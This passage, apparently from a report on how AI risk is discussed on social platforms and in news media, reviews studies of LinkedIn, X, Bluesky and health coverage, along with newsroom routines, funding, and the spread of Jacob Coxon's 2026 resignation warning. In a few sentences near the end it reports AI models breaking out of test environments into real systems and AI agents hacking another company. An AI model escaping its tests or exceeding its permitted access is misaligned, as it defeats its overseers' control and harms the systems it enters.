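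Their label "longtermism" for talk of AGI and extinction is also loose. Philosophers usually use the word for the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years can worry about that without any theory about the far future.

The biggest difficulty is that the two samples were collected differently. For LinkedIn, the researchers searched for Altman's name, hashtag and account, so anyone who wrote about him could appear. For X, they used staff accounts at organisations found through Google with six search phrases, including "AI justice" and "AI harms", so that sample would naturally contain critics of the industry. People who tag a chief executive on LinkedIn often hope to be associated with him, as Stanusch and Rogers point out, so it isn't surprising that they flattered Altman.

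Some of the contrast is probably real, since it fits what LinkedIn users say about the risks of speaking freely. But some may come from how the posts were chosen. Searching X for Altman's name might have turned up plenty of hero-worship, and following the staff of AI ethics organisations on LinkedIn might have turned up more calls for regulation.

### Camps on X

X is also less united than a comparison with LinkedIn can make it look. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers as "strongly evident" there, though they also argue at conferences and have made public bets against one another. Posts on X can reach far beyond these circles, as Jacob Coxon's warning did in September 2026, but the people who argue about AI every day follow one another closely.

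In 2025 a researcher used that habit to map the debate. He chose about 50 X accounts that he considered serious about AI, then used data on whom they followed to find others. He left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and ended up with about 740 accounts and 400,000 posts. An AI model summarised each person's views, and he grouped the summaries into five camps:

- People who expect AGI within about ten years and see catastrophic risks, but think that good institutions and testing can manage them.
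- People who think that superintelligence will kill everyone by default and want an international halt.
- People who want to build AGI quickly by making models larger, and to fix safety problems along the way.
- People who think the greater danger is a few companies controlling AI, and who want models that anyone can download and inspect.
- People who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and want more attention paid to present harms.

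Labels such as "doomer" or "critic" hide disagreements between these camps. The first two take the risk of catastrophe seriously but disagree about whether companies should keep building AI. The last two distrust the leading companies, but releasing a powerful model to everyone won't reassure someone who mainly worries about fake sexual images.

The map is rough. A different starting list of 50 accounts could have produced different camps. The map also leaves out the most famous accounts, which many ordinary users are most likely to see. It is still a helpful guide to the positions people on X take, but it doesn't show how many users hold each one.

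### Bluesky and Truth Social

A second researcher on the same project compared Bluesky with Truth Social, as stand-ins for the American left and right. Both had about two million daily users, many of whom had left Twitter for political reasons. The two researchers downloaded roughly 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and had GPT-5 extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each. Where users of both sites discussed the same subject, the model listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. Some of these points were duplicates, and the model sometimes took jokes literally.

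The write-up stated that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. One reader pointed out that the accompanying chart seemed to show 64% of Bluesky's claims as only "somewhat negative" and 15% as "very negative", which would make strong hostility more common on Truth Social. One of the two researchers replied that the work was quick and exploratory and couldn't support firm conclusions. He was more confident that Bluesky had almost no posts in favour of AI, because even a manual search had turned up hardly any.

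Discussion of AI on Bluesky is mostly negative whether the text or the chart is right, but the two show opposite results for which side's voters are angrier.

Bluesky's users also don't all react to AI news in the same way. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied 17 groups, from AI researchers to marine biologists. They identified each group's members through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that users share. Their test case was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost roughly $590 billion in market value in a day.

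They wanted to know whether people posted about DeepSeek because of the news itself or because others in their group were already posting about it. For this they adapted a model of how diseases spread. A user counted as "infected" for 24 hours after mentioning DeepSeek. In the model, the rate at which a user who hasn't yet joined in starts posting is:

**β × (number of accounts they follow that are now posting about it) + μ**

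Here β measures how strongly each of those accounts draws the user in, and μ covers everything outside the group, such as television news. To estimate μ on the day of the news, the researchers looked at users who followed nobody already posting about DeepSeek. They then calculated a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a virus:

**R₀ = (β ÷ γ) × λ**

In this formula, γ is the rate at which people stop posting about the subject, and λ measures how strongly the pattern of who follows whom in the group can amplify a discussion. If R₀ is above 1, a conversation can initially grow within the group without further news, but if it is below 1, the conversation dies out unless outside events keep it going.

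The clearest contrast was between activists for and against AI. The news provoked both groups about equally, with the outside rate μ rising to about 110 times its usual level that day. But supporters of AI then kept one another talking for longer. Their R₀ at the peak was 1.81, compared with 1.08 among opponents, and their activity peaked almost three days after the news, about a day and a half later than opponents' activity.

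These two groups were small, with roughly 69 of 349 supporters (about 20%) and 94 of 588 opponents (about 16%) mentioning DeepSeek. Huynh and colleagues give no margin of error for R₀, and their model may inflate it by treating people who return to the subject as new participants. Starter packs also favour well-known accounts. The method counts only mentions, so it doesn't distinguish a user who praised DeepSeek from one who called it a threat to privacy.

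People who oppose AI aren't always interested in AI news. One group consisted of 2,398 artists from communities that explicitly oppose AI. Only 1.2% of them mentioned DeepSeek, compared with 10.7% of the AI researchers.

Huynh and colleagues also followed posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. Discussion usually came in short bursts. Posts about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, jumped when a new version came out and again during a scandal over sexual images of children, and fell back each time. Claude was an exception. Posts about it had already increased in early 2026, before a controversy over its military use, and they stayed at the higher level. On Bluesky, then, a harmful incident can get as much sudden attention as a new product.

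### YouTube, TikTok and Reddit

Many people also hear about AI from videos. *AI as We Describe It* compares how news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit cover the use of language models in health. The researchers collected 62,783 items from December 2022 to December 2024 and kept the 21,773 that were about this subject. They then used an AI model to record which risks each item mentioned.

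| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Put the subject in a wider social context | Explained how language models produce text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 31.5% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 12.7% | Under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 6.2% | 1.1% |

The most commonly mentioned risks concerned information, such as a chatbot inventing a reference or giving bad advice about a knee injury. These appeared in 78.9% of news articles, 76.1% of YouTube videos and 56.8% of press releases, and less often on TikTok and Reddit. Few items on any channel discussed how AI might weaken the relationship between patients and the people who care for them (3.3% on TikTok and 6.2% on Reddit).

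TikTok and Reddit users were especially interested in using AI for therapy and companionship, which are some of its most sensitive uses, but they were also less likely to mention risks. The researchers note that this leaves a gap for professionals to fill, because news articles and press releases focused more on diagnosis and other clinical work.

News had the least positive tone, neutral on average, while TikTok and YouTube had the most positive. Speakers on the two video sites also sounded more certain, using more words like "definitely" and fewer like "maybe". One speaker described chatbots as "the doctors you can always trust".

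Length explains some of these differences. The study counted a risk the same way whether a speaker mentioned it once or discussed it for ten minutes, so longer transcripts had more chances to include one. The typical YouTube transcript was about 14 times as long as the typical TikTok one. But length can't explain everything, because press releases were nearly as long as news articles and mentioned information risks much less often. A likelier reason for that gap is that universities and hospitals write press releases to promote their own research.

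The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 100 items, the model found about 79% of the risks that people identified, and people confirmed about 72% of the risks it marked. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between YouTube's 31% and TikTok's 0.2% for explaining how models work is much too large to dismiss. The study covers only health, and people may talk differently about AI taking their jobs or escaping human control.

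### Differences that recur

The best-supported difference is that people are more cautious and more positive where what they write could affect their careers. The interviews on self-censorship, the engagement figures and the Altman study all fit this pattern for LinkedIn, although their methods were very different. The health press releases fit it too, since their writers were also representing an employer. The fairest test would be to have the same people post the same warning on several sites, but none of these studies did that.

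People don't always talk more about AI risk when their employers aren't watching. X users in the Altman study criticised the industry freely, but TikTok and Reddit users in the health study mentioned risks less often than journalists did. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of people were posting, for different reasons. The X sample came from the staff of organisations that study or build AI, many of whom think about its harms for a living, while a TikTok user may just want to share a good recipe from ChatGPT.

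Groups on one site can also differ as much as whole sites do. The accounts on X ranged from people who want to halt AI to people racing to build it. Reddit had the widest range of emotional tone of the five health channels, and activists on Bluesky kept discussing the same story for different lengths of time. A reporter who quotes three angry posts as "the reaction on X" may be describing only one group there.

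## How do news organisations report AI risk?

News organisations that cover the harms of AI write mostly about jobs, elections, privacy and bias. Only a small minority of their articles mention extinction, although some of the most widely read ones do. Extinction gets less coverage partly because a reporter has to convince an editor that a worry is news today, while anyone on X can post one at any time.

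### What newsroom routines do to a forecast

Suppose a researcher has thought for years that there is a 5% chance that an AI system will escape human control and cause a disaster within 20 years. Her view isn't news because it hasn't changed, but there may be a story if she resigns, publishes a paper or testifies to a parliament. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper critical of alarming coverage, lists headlines that include "Anthropic warns AI may pose 'Existential risks to humanity' in filing". People had debated this risk for decades, but the filing gave reporters a date and a company to name.

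News coverage of AI follows events. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research that found spikes in articles about generative AI around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Someone who reads only the news could easily mistake a spike in coverage for an increase in risk.

Reporters also need a source they can name. When a researcher puts the risk at 5%, they can check what she said and where she works but not whether the number is right, so they rely on her reputation instead of evidence. A Nobel laureate's hunch will usually get more space than a little-known forecaster's careful estimate. The reasoning behind an estimate might fill 5,000 words on LessWrong, but a news story may reduce it to one quotation.

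Journalists seek out someone who disagrees because conflict makes a story more attractive and fairness requires it. A researcher who warns about AI may therefore be quoted beside a professor who calls such fears science fiction. Readers correctly learn that experts disagree, but two quotations can't show where most experts stand. The pairing can also hide agreement. If the professor puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and wants the same safety tests as the researcher, they disagree only modestly about a number, and few editors would run a story about that. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of a new technology tends to split into extremes, with some people predicting "the nearing apocalypse for industry XYZ or democracy" and others making grand promises.

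A headline has less room than the rest of an article to express uncertainty. "AI could cause disaster, expert warns" is accurate whether the expert puts the probability at 0.1%, 5% or 60%, and it leaves out the kind of disaster. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed 5,846 articles published around ChatGPT's launch, using a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe. Words of warning became much more common. References to a risky situation in general grew more than references to something specific being at risk, and writers more often mentioned "AI dangers" without explaining what they were.

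The same routines work well for harm that has already happened. In one American case, police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. That story has an event, a victim and someone who must answer for it, and journalists can report it without discussing probabilities. Journalists have also found such harms themselves, for example by investigating software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

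### Which risks get the most coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harms in each. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest into the same categories.

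| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual or violent material, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.2% |
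| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

An article could mention several risks, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The existential category's 7.2% also includes wars that start when people lose control of AI, so extinction alone must account for less. Articles in the existential category make up about 2.8% of all the AI articles collected, including those that reported no harm.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in this sorting. Its average score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers dropped six other categories because it performed too badly on them. In the six they kept, it found at least 70% of the cases that people had identified. Even if it missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and wrongly included none, their true share would be only about 10%.

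Societal risks got more coverage than any other type of risk in all six regions the study examined. Coverage of existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% each, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares six countries more closely, using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against a sample of 300 harms that people had sorted. The table covers the 12,385 articles that reported a harm, and shows the share in each country that mentioned each of four of the seven types of risk.

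| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

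South African outlets wrote most about inequality, jobs and similar harms, while British and Australian outlets gave slightly more attention to criminals and propagandists. Allaham and his co-authors suggest that the legacy of apartheid may help explain South Africa's attention to discrimination, but say they lack the local expertise to explain national differences with confidence.

Nearly two-thirds of the articles were American. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. If those newspapers give more space to long investigations or forecasts, the figures will understate that coverage.

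A further category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in about a fifth of American articles. The category covers both loss of control and chatbots that work poorly, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of loss of control alone.

European policy debates show a similar pattern. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) combined language-processing software with close reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the EU's AI Act. It emphasises cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education about AI, and what happens when a risk occurs on a large scale, but not extinction. Officials drafting a law have good reason to concentrate on problems a law can address, so this omission is weak evidence of what they privately fear.

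### What political leaning changes

The six-country study also sorted 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets. The two sides focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots trained on Wikipedia were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour.

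Coverage of AI misuse shows the same split. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of right-wing articles, some of which accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda", and in 36.2% of left-wing articles, where the fears included AI that promotes far-right conspiracy theories. Right-wing outlets paid less attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7%) than left-wing outlets (36.7%) or those just right of centre (40.2%). Only about 460 of the articles came from clearly right-wing outlets, so a few busy websites could strongly affect these numbers.

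Hansen reaches a compatible conclusion about Fox News by a different method, a close analysis of its language since ChatGPT's release. Fox mostly blamed the dangers of AI on China and on a left that it portrayed as pushing its ideology too far, and it made individuals responsible for protecting themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. Blaming China suggests America should build AI faster, and leaving safety to individuals suggests companies need fewer rules. Hansen openly favours a different approach, centred on human flourishing. The study covers only one channel, so it can't show how far Fox's rivals do the same.

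CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) argues that Fox News and *The New York Times* both write about AI in the "paranoid style" that the historian Richard Hofstadter associated with the American right of the McCarthy era. The two outlets could share this style and still disagree completely about who is behind the threat.

In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. American right-wing outlets were also more likely to write about humanity losing control of AI, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards.

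### How much coverage, and how negative?

Newspapers reported concerns about AI long before ChatGPT. An analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which Anthis and colleagues summarise, found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for its use in healthcare. The number of articles about AI surged in 2023. Hertie School's *Understanding the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024) reports that the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors classed 46% of articles about generative AI as negative and found that positive coverage had declined.

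Gilardi and his co-authors describe four competing narratives. The first is that future systems could escape human control and cause extinction. The second, effective accelerationism, is that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, so developers should move fast. The third gives priority to present harms such as deepfakes, and the fourth is that rules should deal with both present and existential risks. The researchers warn that whichever narrative dominates can distort research and policy, and that commercial or political interests may lie behind any of them.

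Other researchers have found that coverage is less negative. JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, describes mainstream coverage of generative AI as mostly positive and finds alarmist tones mainly in unverified sources. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* examined 1,466 news items and found a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's release. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a global study of headlines, which found that most were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

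These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers studied different countries and some scored headlines while others scored whole articles. Tone is also a poor guide to whether an article mentions risk. A cheerful report on a new chatbot may mention in its last paragraph that it could replace call-centre workers. Allaham's method would count that as a societal risk, while software that measures tone would probably rate the article as positive.

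### Is there an "AI panic"?

Some critics think the press has frightened the public about AI. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that news coverage often fuels panic and that existential risk "gets most of the attention". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about the media's turn against technology companies, makes a similar case in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She points to a June 2023 *TIME* cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", and to an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which just 13% were about positive uses of AI.

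Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is about readership. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. A *Financial Times* essay about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story the day it appeared. Reporters she interviewed gave commercial reasons for this kind of coverage, but also a professional one. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company holds nobody to account, and accountability is one of the main purposes of news.

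Only 7.2% of articles about AI's harms up to October 2024 were about existential risk, so the claim that it gets "most of the attention" is wrong for that period if it means most of the articles. Even if each of those articles had five times as many readers as each of the others, they would account for only about 28% of the reading. The critics' claim is more plausible if they mean that a few spectacular stories made a lasting impression, which a count of articles can't measure. Extinction has been in the news much more in 2026, notably after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so its share of articles may have risen since the count ended.

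*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a moral panic was developing around ChatGPT in the Netherlands. Sociologists use "moral panic" for a short burst of hostile public concern that is out of proportion to the threat. In a panic, news coverage should have increased and become more negative, and public attitudes should then have become more negative too. The researchers analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and repeatedly surveyed a panel that began with 2,216 people.

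Coverage rose and then declined, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell. Respondents came to expect a smaller effect on society and became slightly more positive about it. People who used outlets with more articles on ChatGPT were more likely to have heard of it, but the tone of those articles had no detectable effect on their opinions.

This is good evidence against a panic about ChatGPT in the Dutch press in 2023, but weaker evidence against one about AI in general. The software scored only sentences that mentioned ChatGPT, so an article could praise the chatbot, warn in the next paragraph that its successors might cause human extinction, and still count as positive. The study also began a month after ChatGPT's launch, so it would have missed any earlier jump in alarm.

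Other critics apply the ethics researchers' complaint to the news, arguing that coverage of extinction crowds out present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* says these harms include the industry's use of energy and water, its treatment of workers and its appropriation of other people's data. It adds that stories about catastrophe can build support for licensing rules that large AI companies can afford but small competitors can't.

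*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Editors face a tighter limit than readers because a front page has room for only a few stories, and one about extinction may take the place of one about a data centre's water supply. The experiments didn't test whether news organisations make this trade-off.

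### Who pays for AI reporting?

Weiss-Blatt wants journalists who quote a warning about AI to say who funds the person giving it. The same question applies to the journalists, some of whom are paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism to spend several months in newsrooms reporting on AI. The center has supported work at Bloomberg, *TIME*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*, and it runs Transformer, the publication that criticised the AI safety field for being insular. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders. Both fund work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

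Funding of AI journalism by critics of AI caused a dispute in 2025, which Maxwell Tani reported in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had written about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents. One of those opponents, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund the fellowship. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, and NBC added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

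Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that the organisation "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. The education writer Stephen Downes replies that Tarbell has already exercised its influence by the time it has picked the winners.

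Crosson's answer addresses the fear that donors edit articles, but it can't fully settle Downes's objection. Even a neutral selection would put more AI reporters into newsrooms, which is presumably part of what the donors want. This doesn't show that the NBC article was wrong, and according to Semafor, OpenAI was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. But when an organisation in the story funds part of a reporter's salary, the newsroom should tell readers before the other side complains.

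AI companies give newsrooms money too. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a $10 million project with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, half of it in credits for their own products. It began with five American news organisations, including *The Seattle Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, and gave each $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). In July 2026 OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local news through the American Journalism Project, Axios reported.

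These grants mostly pay for tools, such as software for translation or fundraising, while Tarbell pays people to write about AI. Tarbell could therefore influence an individual article more directly, but a newspaper that relies on OpenAI's money and products has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The Pulitzer Center, which itself funds journalism, says this kind of dependence is growing. Newsrooms can have a financial interest on either side, because AI companies also pay some publishers for access to their archives, while other publishers accuse them of violating copyright.

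Reporters also depend on AI companies for information. The companies decide who gets to interview the chief executive or see a new model early, so reporters who want continued access have a reason to be gentle. Researchers who studied British coverage in 2018 called it "an industry-led debate" in their title. When executives are the main source, their warnings get into the news as easily as their promises, though some commentators see both as sales pitches.

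Reporters who get early access to a product don't always cover it favourably. In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of testers try its new Bing chatbot, including the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. The chatbot told him to leave his wife. His article ran on the front page under a headline with the words "Creeped Me Out", and Microsoft's chief technology officer later described it as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Few reporters have an employer that powerful, and a freelancer who wrote the same story might have found it harder to be invited again.

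## How does a warning reach the general public?

A specialist's warning usually reaches the general public through people who already have an audience, such as journalists, politicians and celebrities. In September 2026 a warning from the AI researcher Jacob Coxon reached all three groups within about two days. Better-known researchers had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences, and people still disagree about why Coxon's spread so far.

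### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything himself. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon published seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

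Several current Anthropic employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added his estimate of the odds. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. News sites quickly reported this. By about half past midnight in California, The Next Web had published Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), which included Hubinger's reply.

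On Wednesday Coxon spoke to Axios and to the television interviewer Anderson Cooper. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the Cooper interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). Someone created a Wikipedia article about Coxon the same day, and Gizmodo reports that his posts scared the singer Sheryl Crow. He told CBS that AI development didn't look very different from "Terminator", and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* includes the comparison near the top.

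Politicians responded just as quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agreed with Coxon on Wednesday and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By Thursday the Republican senator Ted Cruz had told ABC that he was preparing a bill on "catastrophic risks" from AI, according to the South Korean reporter 정 (2026) in *'재앙적 AI 위험'...美 의회 "규제법 준비" vs 국방부 "과도한 조치*. Lichtenberg reports in Fortune that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

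Some of this work had started before Coxon resigned. Six members of the House of Representatives had introduced a bill in July to require independent security audits of the most advanced models. The records that Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded from OpenAI were about an incident in which its AI agents had hacked another company. Coxon probably sped up a debate that Congress was already having.

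Lichtenberg describes the response as bipartisan, which was true of the first two days. On Thursday a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, dismissed talk of extinction as a "doom loop". The following Monday President Trump attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives who wanted regulation, according to Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). By 23 September some Republicans in Congress considered the warnings a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

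### How many people saw it?

Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets give similar figures for views rather than people, and X can count several views from one person who sees a post more than once. A hundred million different people would equal four-fifths of X's daily mobile users in January.

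Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. The table adds later view counts for Coxon's post from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Emily Forlini (2026) in Fortune, and paddo.

| Author of the post | Reported views | Time of the count |
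|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Over 115 million | The next day |
| Jacob Coxon | Over 150 million | After two days |
| Jacob Coxon | 169 million | After five days |

The figures for Leike and Sharma need some caution. Fortune used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article, although an editor checked it. The blogger paddo writes that Coxon had 28 times as many views as Leike, but this may not be independent confirmation. 169 million divided by 6.1 million is about 28, so paddo may have used Fortune's number. Sharma's count stops after two days, and his post may have gained many more views later.

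Even so, these problems can't explain such a large gap. Leike's post would have needed 16 times as many views as Fortune reports to reach 100 million.

About two-thirds of the 169 million views of Coxon's post had arrived by some point on Wednesday. The post passed 100 million overnight, before Cooper interviewed him or Sanders responded, so television and politicians can't have caused the first surge, though they may have kept it going. The *Journal* story could have contributed from the start.

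### Why did Coxon's warning spread further?

Coxon's warning may have drawn such a large response partly because of what it said. He told readers that AI might kill them within a few years. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but its best-known line, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was alarming but vague. Blunt wording can't be enough on its own, though. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but drew a smaller response.

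Lichtenberg's main explanation is that many Americans were already angry about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Three separate opinion trackers found that the public turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

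The timing fits, since Leike posted long before this change and Sharma posted just as it began. Michael, the Pentagon official, offered much the same explanation to belittle the warning, saying that fear of data centres and of change had come together in one well-written tweet. But someone angry about her electricity bill may distrust AI companies without having any obvious reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know whether the people who shared Coxon's post also opposed data centres.

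Coxon himself told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. The newsletter Interconnects compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says that incidents like these and AI's recent successes in mathematics had dried the ground out. This explanation has an advantage over the one about data centres, because the incidents involved the danger Coxon was warning about, AI that people can't control.

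His colleagues' support also made the story harder to dismiss as the complaint of an unhappy junior employee who had left after four months. The head of the company's alignment science team said publicly that he was right, which is unusual. The entertainment site TheWrap put current staff's agreement in the headline of Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Support also came from outside the company. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

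The July 2026 letter about pacing AI development doesn't fit either of these explanations well. It followed OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Far more insiders backed it than backed Coxon, yet it didn't cause the same political reaction. Its request was also much drier than his warning.

### Did someone plan it?

Some critics attribute Coxon's success to a campaign. The AI researcher Goertzel argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he trained a large model, and that its network helped him choose his timing. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics, and a 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruist causes. He concedes that the exact amount of the scholarship is "online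 gossip".

Two weeks after the resignation, the technology news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, according to a summary reposted on the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*). Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The firm's clients include many prominent people in AI safety, and one source said it had also booked Nate Soares, who campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, for interviews that coincided with the resignation.

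Interconnects takes a middle position. It notes that Coxon arranged the *Journal* story in advance and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. It speculates, without proof, that Coxon asked advocacy groups to share his posts. It calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and says that probably no one involved expected the post to spread so widely.

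Planning of this sort can explain why a little-known researcher was in a national newspaper and on television within a day, but it explains the 100 million views poorly. Safety groups have had publicists, sympathetic journalists and group chats for years, and would have reached an audience that size before if these could reliably produce one. Goertzel's evidence about Coxon's past bears on whether Coxon's fears were new, not on why so many people saw them.

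Chance probably mattered a great deal. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were split into eight separate groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. One song finished first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but otherwise a song's success depended largely on small early differences.

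X also shows people what others have already liked and shared, so the same thing can happen there. The summer's incidents are the best-supported explanation for why a warning like Coxon's could spread so widely in September, but they don't explain why his was the one that did. If a few well-followed accounts had been offline that evening, another researcher's resignation might have become famous instead.

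### The two-step flow of communication

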